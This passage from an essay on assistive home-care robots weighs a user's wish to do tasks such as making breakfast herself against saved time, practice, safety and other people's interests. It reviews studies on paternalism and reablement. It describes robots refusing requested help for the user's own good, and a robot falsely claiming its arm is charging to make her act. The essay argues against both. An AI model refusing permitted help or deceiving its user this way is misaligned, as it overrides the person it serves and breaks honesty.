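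A list like this gets long if the task has many steps, since even four steps can be shared in 16 ways. The robot should leave out any option that takes longer and gives her nothing she wants, such as opening the jar. It might show her three or four of the rest on a Sunday and then follow her choice all week. Her son could read the same list, but he has no right to choose from it for her if her wish is a claim against other people's convenience, as the earlier moral argument suggests it may be.

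### Penalties, rules and doing nothing

A penalty suits a task that the person likes to do but would give up if that saved enough time. She may enjoy watering the plants and still be glad if the robot does it on the morning of a hospital appointment. With a penalty, she can keep the task on ordinary days and doesn't have to give the robot a new instruction on the others. A penalty also works when the robot is unsure what she wants, because the robot can shrink the penalty in proportion to its uncertainty.

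For breakfast, she needs a rule, because she has said that she makes it herself and hasn't said how much saved time would justify the robot taking over. With a penalty, whether the robot respects her wish depends on every other number in the objective. It could override her when her hands slow down, when a software update speeds up the arm, or when a designer decides to count effort more heavily. A rule holds in all these cases, but it can leave the planner with no plan. Suppose she has told the robot that she makes breakfast and that it must be ready on time, but she has to leave in eight minutes and making it takes her ten. The robot should not quietly drop either rule. It can tell her that there are eight minutes left and offer to slice the bread, which would cut the time to 6.5 minutes, or to open the jar and do the spreading, which would cut it to 7.5 and leave her the slicing.

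Neither a penalty nor a rule works properly unless the robot can also choose to do nothing. This is easy to overlook because engineers usually want a robot to keep busy, and some planners are designed to reduce idle time. As Merlo and colleagues' robot shows, even a very strong preference only delays a takeover if the robot must always pick some task from the list.

The designer can add waiting to the list as an action with its own cost, perhaps 10 on Merlo and colleagues' scale. The robot would then do the neutral tasks and the ones she had handed over, which cost at most 1, and would wait when only the toast was left at 100. But relying on that number alone would not be safe. If the bread were more than ten times as far from her hand as the nearest other object, the toast would cost less than 10 and the robot would make it. If she made a mistake, the toast would cost 0.1 or less. The designer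 should therefore give the toast a cost of zero, treated as a ban, so that waiting is the action that remains.

Even with the ban, the planner should include waiting as an action, so that the robot can keep listening. Merlo and colleagues' planner runs until no task on its list succeeds. A robot with only banned tasks left might therefore stop planning, as if breakfast were finished, while she was still slicing the bread.

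In a planner that counts minutes, the penalty for waiting should depend on who is affected. If the woman is busy with the toast and nobody else needs anything, the penalty should be zero. The robot's time isn't worth anything to her, so the planner shouldn't penalize an idle arm. If her daughter is waiting for a cup of tea, each minute should add to the penalty, and the robot should pour the tea unless her mother has claimed that too. If the woman puts down the knife and says, "You finish it," she has handed over the task, and the robot no longer has a reason to wait.

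## When may a robot act against the person's wish?

A robot can act against a person's wish by taking over a task the person wants to do or by refusing one the person wants done. Suppose the woman with the tremor has banned her robot from touching her breakfast. One morning she doesn't notice that she has left a dishcloth against a hot pan, and the robot could take the pan away. On another morning she is tired and asks for toast, but the robot refuses because someone has set it to keep her hands in practice.

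Both can be paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) describe ableist paternalism, which assumes that disabled people need someone to help, save or tutor them just because they are disabled. A robot that takes the knife from her because her hands shake is "helping" in this sense, and one that refuses to make the toast is tutoring her. A fair test is whether anyone would do the same to a person without a disability. For example, ordinary toasters aren't designed to refuse people who need more exercise.

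The person may not notice the interference. Ghosh and colleagues count a robot's action as paternalistic if it is meant to benefit the user and she either doesn't want it or doesn't know its purpose. A robot that claimed its arm was charging, so that she would butter her own bread, would meet this definition. So would a household robot that reduced its help from week to week, as some therapy robots do, if nobody had told her. Ghosh and colleagues call this "robot-mediated" paternalism because a robot has no intentions, and the people who designed it and set it up are responsible.

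Some overrides are not paternalistic. If her son has the robot make breakfast so that he can call her earlier, he is disregarding her wish for his own convenience. He then has to justify the setting by its benefit to him, and he can't claim that it is for her sake.

### Should a robot ever know best?

In *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, Liedo (2024) argues that robots for competent older adults should never act paternalistically. Her example is ROB-IN, a Spanish project to build a home robot that fetches things, helps with eating and drinking, leads exercises and passes health information to carers. Its intended users can make their own decisions, so she presumes that they may decide about their own well-being, even if they sometimes choose badly.

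She also draws on Tsung-Hsing Ho's argument that paternalism is permissible only within a certain kind of personal relationship. A parent may forbid a child to eat more candy, but a stranger may not, even if the stranger is right. On this view, a robot may not act paternalistically, because nobody has that kind of relationship with it. If a woman who should avoid salt keeps adding it to her food, her daughter might be justified in taking it off the table, but the robot would not be. Liedo adds that the robot need not settle such conflicts, because the user's relatives and health workers can.

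This works well for salt, which does its harm over years, but less well for a dishcloth that is about to catch fire. John Stuart Mill made an exception for this kind of emergency in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may hold him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The woman doesn't want to set fire to her kitchen either, so a robot that moves the cloth hardly goes against her wishes. The exception is narrow, because Mill thought that someone who knows the risk should usually be free to take it.

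Liedo's conclusion also allows exceptions. She says that these robots should not act paternalistically "in the absence of human supervision", and that a robot may take part in people's paternalistic acts if those acts are justified. The robot then acts for the daughter, who does have the right relationship. But this depends on the daughter's supervision, and she is hardly supervising the robot if she tells it in January to withhold the salt and doesn't think about it again until June.

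### Refusing help so that she practices

The strongest argument for a robot refusing to help comes from reablement, care that helps people regain or keep the ability to do daily tasks themselves. A reablement worker might stand by while a man just home from the hospital washes himself, and help only where he gets stuck. If too much help makes people less able, a robot that always helps when asked could leave the woman with fewer choices next year than she has now.

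The evidence that reablement works better than usual care is weak. *Interprofessional homebased reablement intervention for older adults in Sweden* (Gustafsson, Söderman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 237 people aged 65 or over who had applied for home care. For up to three months, a team that included nurses, therapists and social workers helped one group towards goals such as climbing stairs or showering alone. The other group had the municipality's usual care, which could also include rehabilitation. Both groups improved, and three months after the program there was no significant difference between them. Life satisfaction averaged 70.0 out of 100 with reablement and 67.5 with usual care. People needed an average of 30.7 hours of home care with reablement and 33.5 with usual care. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

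*The components and effects of home rehabilitation on activities of daily living* (Högstedt, Grooten and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 randomized trials of home rehabilitation with 4,948 people. Only three tested reablement. Together they showed no significant effect on physical performance or on how well people did the tasks they had chosen to work on, and the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low to very low. They also excluded programs delivered mainly by home-help staff, although reablement typically works through such staff.

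Other kinds of training did somewhat better. Practicing everyday activities improved basic self-care by 0.29 standard deviations, a small effect supported by moderate-certainty evidence. Exercise programs improved it by 0.43, but the evidence was of low certainty. Practicing activities did not significantly improve more complex tasks, which include preparing meals. So there is some reason to think practice would help the woman dress herself, but less reason to think it would help her make breakfast.

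*Time-limited home-care reablement services* (Cochrane, Furlong and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the evidence could neither support nor refute reablement. Neither of the two studies it found reported whether users were satisfied. ARIIA (2026), an Australian review for the aged-care sector, is more favorable, but it assesses rehabilitation, reablement and restorative care together, so some of the benefit may come from exercise.

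The comparison groups in these trials got ordinary care, not a robot that did everything, so the results don't show that practice is useless. Even strong results would not justify refusing help, because people in reablement agree to take part and work towards their own goals. None of the trials randomly assigned people who had asked for help to be refused it.

### Marie and the glass of water

The European project ACCOMPANY, which adapted the Care-O-bot service robot for older people's homes, considered refusal directly. ACCOMPANY's *A Tentative Proposal for an Ethical Framework* (2014) defines autonomy as the ability to set goals and choose the means, and independence as the ability to carry out one's goals without other people's permission or assistance. These are close to decisional and executional autonomy. The project's other values were safety, privacy, social connectedness and enablement,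 which means helping people keep or regain abilities. A robot that fetches whatever its user asks for respects her autonomy but may do little for enablement. *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) gives autonomy priority over the other values for frail older people who have the capacity to decide.

For *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?* (2016), Bedaf, Draper and colleagues held 21 focus groups in the Netherlands, Britain and France with potential users: 55 older people, 30 informal carers and 37 professional carers. The groups discussed the story of Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers that heal better if she moves around. Her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen and let the robot carry her drink back. Marie finds walking uncomfortable and is afraid of falling, so she sends the robot for water and stays in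 her chair. The groups discussed whether the robot could refuse to go without her.

Most participants thought that Marie should decide. "If they say 'no' it should be 'no', shouldn't it?" said one older person in France. Some professional carers made exceptions, usually for safety. Some also argued that a robot that did everything could undermine people's independence, because they had seen clients ask why they should make an effort when someone was there to do it for them. Independence was the main reason for refusing Marie, but it came up only in the carers' groups, not among the older people whom the robot would be refusing. The discussions followed no fixed questionnaire, so older participants may have cared about independence without saying so.

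Participants also worried that Marie might stop drinking. Bedaf and colleagues conclude that the robot would eventually have to fetch the water. But if Marie knows this, she can wait. The refusal would work only if she didn't know, or if the robot would let her go thirsty.

A suggestion is less intrusive than a refusal. The robot could offer to walk with Marie and carry the glass, then fetch it alone if she says no. All three kinds of group found reminders useful as long as they didn't become nagging. They were more divided about pushing people towards healthy behavior. One participant who had spent four months in a chair said that people in her position need a lot of persuasion to get up. Another pointed out that the robot wouldn't know whether Marie's leg hurt more that day or she had a hangover. The participants were discussing a story, and might have felt differently after a week with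 a robot that refused or nagged them.

### May she simply choose the easy way?

The simplest objection to a robot refusing to help is that a competent adult may choose the easier option. People take the elevator when they could climb the stairs, and nobody stops them for their own good. Some of the older participants in the focus groups made a similar point about smoking and drinking.

One reply is that making things easier for her now may leave her with fewer choices later. Liedo accepts this kind of reasoning for children, since parents who push a reluctant child to read widen what he can do later in life. But an adult is entitled to decide that for herself. The reply also holds only if refusing help preserves people's abilities, and the trials don't show that it does.

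A robot's refusal to help can be paternalistic even where a human carer's would not be. Human carers often decline requests, and we don't usually accuse a busy carer of paternalism when she says, "You can manage that yourself." She may have other people to visit and a sore back to look after. If the robot would otherwise stand idle, the only person who supposedly gains from its refusal is the one who asked for help.

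The most persuasive argument for letting the robot refuse is that the person may want it to. Suppose she says on Sunday, "Make me do my own breakfast this week, even if I ask you not to," and on Tuesday she asks for toast. She had more time to think on Sunday, but on Tuesday she knows how her hands feel. The robot can't tell whether she is being lazy or has slept badly. It should remind her what she said, ask whether she still wants the toast, and make it if she does, because refusing all week would leave her no way to cancel her own instruction. If she wants stronger protection against weak moments, she could set the robot to wait ten minutes before helping.

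Many focus-group participants thought that someone who accepts a robot into her home has agreed to cooperate with it, and one compared ignoring it to seeing a doctor and then not taking the medicine. The comparison doesn't support letting the robot refuse a task, because a doctor may not force a patient to take her medicine. Agreeing to have a robot is also much less specific than agreeing that it may refuse to make toast.

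### A walk back from therapy

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked a wider range of people about a robot planned for a Swiss nursing home. The robot would find a resident, remind her of a therapy session and walk with her to the room. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

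All of these groups agreed that if a resident refuses therapy, respecting her autonomy comes before promoting her well-being. But every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade her first. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice.

Residents and caregivers disagreed about the walk back to the residents' rooms. Some residents wanted to go alone. One didn't want to have to tell the robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it. Caregivers worried that some residents couldn't judge the danger, and one said that "in this case, safety comes first". Their objection was also partly about their own workload, because they have to search for residents who don't turn up, which takes time away from the others.

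Zhong and Schmiedel side with the resident. They suggest that the robot negotiate with her, accept her decision to walk alone and then notify the staff. This is much milder than following her against her will, but notifying someone can also be paternalistic. Ghosh and colleagues describe María, who has had a stroke and doesn't want a robot to alert her son Matthew about her health. They hold that each alert without her consent would be paternalistic. The nursing-home robot could avoid this problem if residents agreed beforehand what it would report, and if it told them each time it did so. Otherwise, the robot may accept a resident's decision and then alert a nurse who overrules it.

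That answer came from one nursing home, and the robot would not have done anyone's household tasks. But the ACCOMPANY groups gave a similar answer. According to Zhong and Schmiedel, Draper and Sorell's analysis of those discussions found that participants put autonomy first except where safety was at risk.

### The hot pan

Safety is a good reason to override a wish only if the danger is real, and a robot will often be wrong about that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman cooks on 300 mornings a year and would burn herself on three of them. The robot detects all three dangers but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 297 mornings, so about 15 of its 18 alarms are mistaken. If it responds to each alarm by saying "the cloth is touching the pan", she has to put up with 15 unnecessary remarks a year, but if it takes the pan out of her hand, it spoils 15 breakfasts and may spill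 hot fat on her.

The robot should warn her first if there is time. If she doesn't react, it can move the cloth or turn off the burner, both of which she can easily reverse. It should touch the pan only if nothing milder would work in time. Once the danger has passed, it should let her take over making breakfast again. Burned toast or an uneven layer of jam doesn't count as a danger, so the robot shouldn't automatically correct her mistakes the way Merlo and colleagues' planner does.

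She may also know about a risk and accept it. If she pours her own tea although she has scalded herself before, the robot can offer to fill the kettle only halfway or to hold the cup steady. If she declines, it should let her pour. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) quotes a warning by Sharkey and Sharkey that restraining people to prevent harm could be a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics". Almost every kitchen task carries some risk of injury, so a robot that prevented every harm would have to do all the cooking.

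Danger to other people is different, because she can't accept a risk on their behalf. If she lives in an apartment building and leaves the gas on unlit, her neighbors could die. The robot should tell her at once, and if she doesn't turn off the gas within a few seconds, it should do so itself, even if she has told it to stay away from the stove. It can act on weaker evidence than when only she is at risk. But it should only turn off the gas and still let her make the toast.

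### Dementia

Liedo's argument applies only to people who can make their own decisions. She says that someone who loses this capacity is no longer a suitable user for a robot like ROB-IN. That would be hard on a woman who develops dementia after years of living with her robot, since she would lose it just as she came to need more help.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest thinking of autonomy as a continuum. They accept that carers of people with dementia sometimes have to intervene for safety, and that good care can include overriding a person's decision. But a person may be able to make one decision and not another. A woman with dementia may not realize that the pan is hot but still know that she wants to butter the bread. The robot can then handle the pan and let her do the buttering.

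Before the robot takes over even the pan, the people around her should try to make the task safer. They could replace the gas stove or have the robot lay out the breakfast things in the order she needs them. Practice may still be worthwhile. *Implementing reablement for community dwelling people with dementia* describes one client with dementia whose physical functioning improved during a reablement program, though one case is very weak evidence.

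Her wishes may change from day to day, so that she happily makes toast on Monday but pushes the bread away on Tuesday. Nobody needs to work out which is her true wish, because she can have a good breakfast either way. The robot should offer her the knife each morning and follow her response, including gestures. She also needs a way to stop the robot that she will remember, such as pushing its arm away. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* describes PARO, a robot seal with its switch hidden between its tail fins, which older people with dementia did not know how to turn off.

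An earlier instruction is harder to apply once a person has dementia. Suppose the woman said years ago that she would always make her own breakfast, and now the kitchen frightens her. Her instruction shows what used to matter to her, but she gave it when she enjoyed making breakfast, and it would be cruel to hold her to it. Or suppose she said that the robot should do everything once she became ill, and now she reaches cheerfully for the butter knife. The robot should let her use it. In both cases her present wish is harmless, so there is little reason to override it. If it were dangerous, her earlier instruction could help someone who knows her well decide what to do, but the robot should not make that decision alone.

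### When someone else pays for her slowness

The woman's ten-minute breakfast may also delay other people. Suppose a paid carer stays with her until she has eaten and then visits four more people. If each person takes six minutes longer than planned because they like to do things themselves, the carer reaches the last one 24 minutes late. That person may need help to get out of bed, so their complaint is serious.

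This is a conflict between people's interests, not a case of paternalism, so the robot should be honest about the reason. If it says "Your carer has to leave at nine", the woman can take that into account. Saying "You look tired, let me do that" would hide the real reason and suggest that she can't cope.

Before anyone asks her to give up making her breakfast, the robot should save the carer's time elsewhere. It could make the bed and wash last night's dishes while she butters the toast. If she is safe with the robot nearby, the carer could leave before she has finished. The robot should ask her to hand over part of the task only if these steps don't save enough time. It should start with the slicing, where its help saves the most time.

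A housemate who needs the kitchen at eight has as much right to it as she does. The two could agree on times, and the robot could remind her at ten to eight. If she is still spreading jam at eight, the robot can help her move to the table. It has no reason to finish making the toast for her, because the housemate only needs the counter.

A person's agreement may not mean much if people keep asking for it. Felber, Tian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 156 papers in *Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies* and found reports that older people may accept technology to avoid being a burden on others. A woman who is told every morning that someone is waiting for her may let the robot take over her breakfast out of guilt.

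### Who should set the weight?

The user has the best claim to decide how much her wish to do a task counts against saved time, practice or safety, because the task is part of her own life. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) cites research in which many older adults preferred AI agents that only react to them and leave every decision to them. But the people around her will often have more control over the robot's settings than she does, and they have their own interests.

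A French informal carer in the ACCOMPANY groups said that the family wants reassurance, and that care workers want to keep the person safe even if she doesn't want that. A son who lives far away may worry less if the robot does all his mother's cooking and sends him a message afterwards. He doesn't have to sit through the dull morning this leaves her with, so he is likely to give too little weight to her wish to cook. *Care Monitoring and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) discusses similar tensions that arise when a care robot also monitors the person it helps.

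Clinicians know more about the risks and what practice can achieve, but they may judge the robot by the outcomes they are responsible for, such as how well an ulcer heals. They may give less weight to an afternoon with a cat on one's lap, which was one of Marie's reasons for putting her leg down. Clinicians can also disagree with other professionals. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study in which Kim and others asked about a camera that watches for falls in an older person's bathroom. When the person in the scenario asked for the filming to stop, medical staff were concerned for her dignity and autonomy, while caregivers saw watching her as part of their duty.

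A care provider's interests can lead to either kind of override. A provider with too few staff gains when the robot makes every breakfast quickly, while one that has to pay for help over many years gains when the robot refuses and people learn to manage with less. *Evaluating the Modified Barthel Index for Policy and Practice in Reablement* notes that reablement programs aim to reduce long-term reliance on health services. That is a reasonable aim for a public service, but it means those who pay for care may save money through a refusal they describe as good for the user.

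Manufacturers may choose settings that are too cautious about danger and too ready to take over, because they could be sued if a user is burned but are rarely sued for having a robot make toast that the user wanted to make herself. They also like to demonstrate what a robot can do, which is difficult if it stands by while the user does the task.

The woman should therefore set the weight on tasks that mainly affect her, with advice from the others if she wants it. Her daughter or carer can ask for limits that protect their own time, and a clinician can recommend practice, but the robot should show her every such setting and who asked for it. The manufacturer should fix only the responses to serious and immediate danger. These rules don't protect her if she could lose the robot by saying no, because she may then agree to settings she doesn't want. Some informal carers in the ACCOMPANY groups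 thought that if a user didn't follow the robot's instructions, someone could take it away and give it to someone else.

### Standards and the UN convention

Robot-ethics codes support this arrangement only in general terms. *Applying Ethical Canvas For HRI Applications* (2020) quotes a code by Riek and others whose overall principle is respect for persons, including their autonomy and bodily and mental integrity, but criticizes such codes for giving researchers little practical guidance. BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots, is non-binding guidance for identifying ethical hazards and reducing their risks, much as designers do for physical hazards. A designer who followed it could treat an unwanted takeover as a hazard, but would still have to decide how much delay is acceptable to avoid one.

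The 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities binds states, not robot makers. Article 3 lists individual autonomy, including the freedom to make one's own choices, among its general principles. Article 26 requires states to provide rehabilitation programs that help people attain and maintain maximum independence, and these programs must be voluntary. A public service that used robots to refuse help to people who had never agreed to practice would be hard to reconcile with Article 26.

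Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to the support they need to use it. Measures that affect this capacity must respect the person's rights, will and preferences. They must also be proportionate, be as brief as possible, undergo regular independent review and be free of conflicts of interest. The article mainly concerns arrangements such as guardianship, so it doesn't directly govern everyday tasks such as buttering toast, but it would be a good standard for a robot's settings too. That standard would rule out letting a care company decide when the robot refuses help if the company saves money from each refusal.
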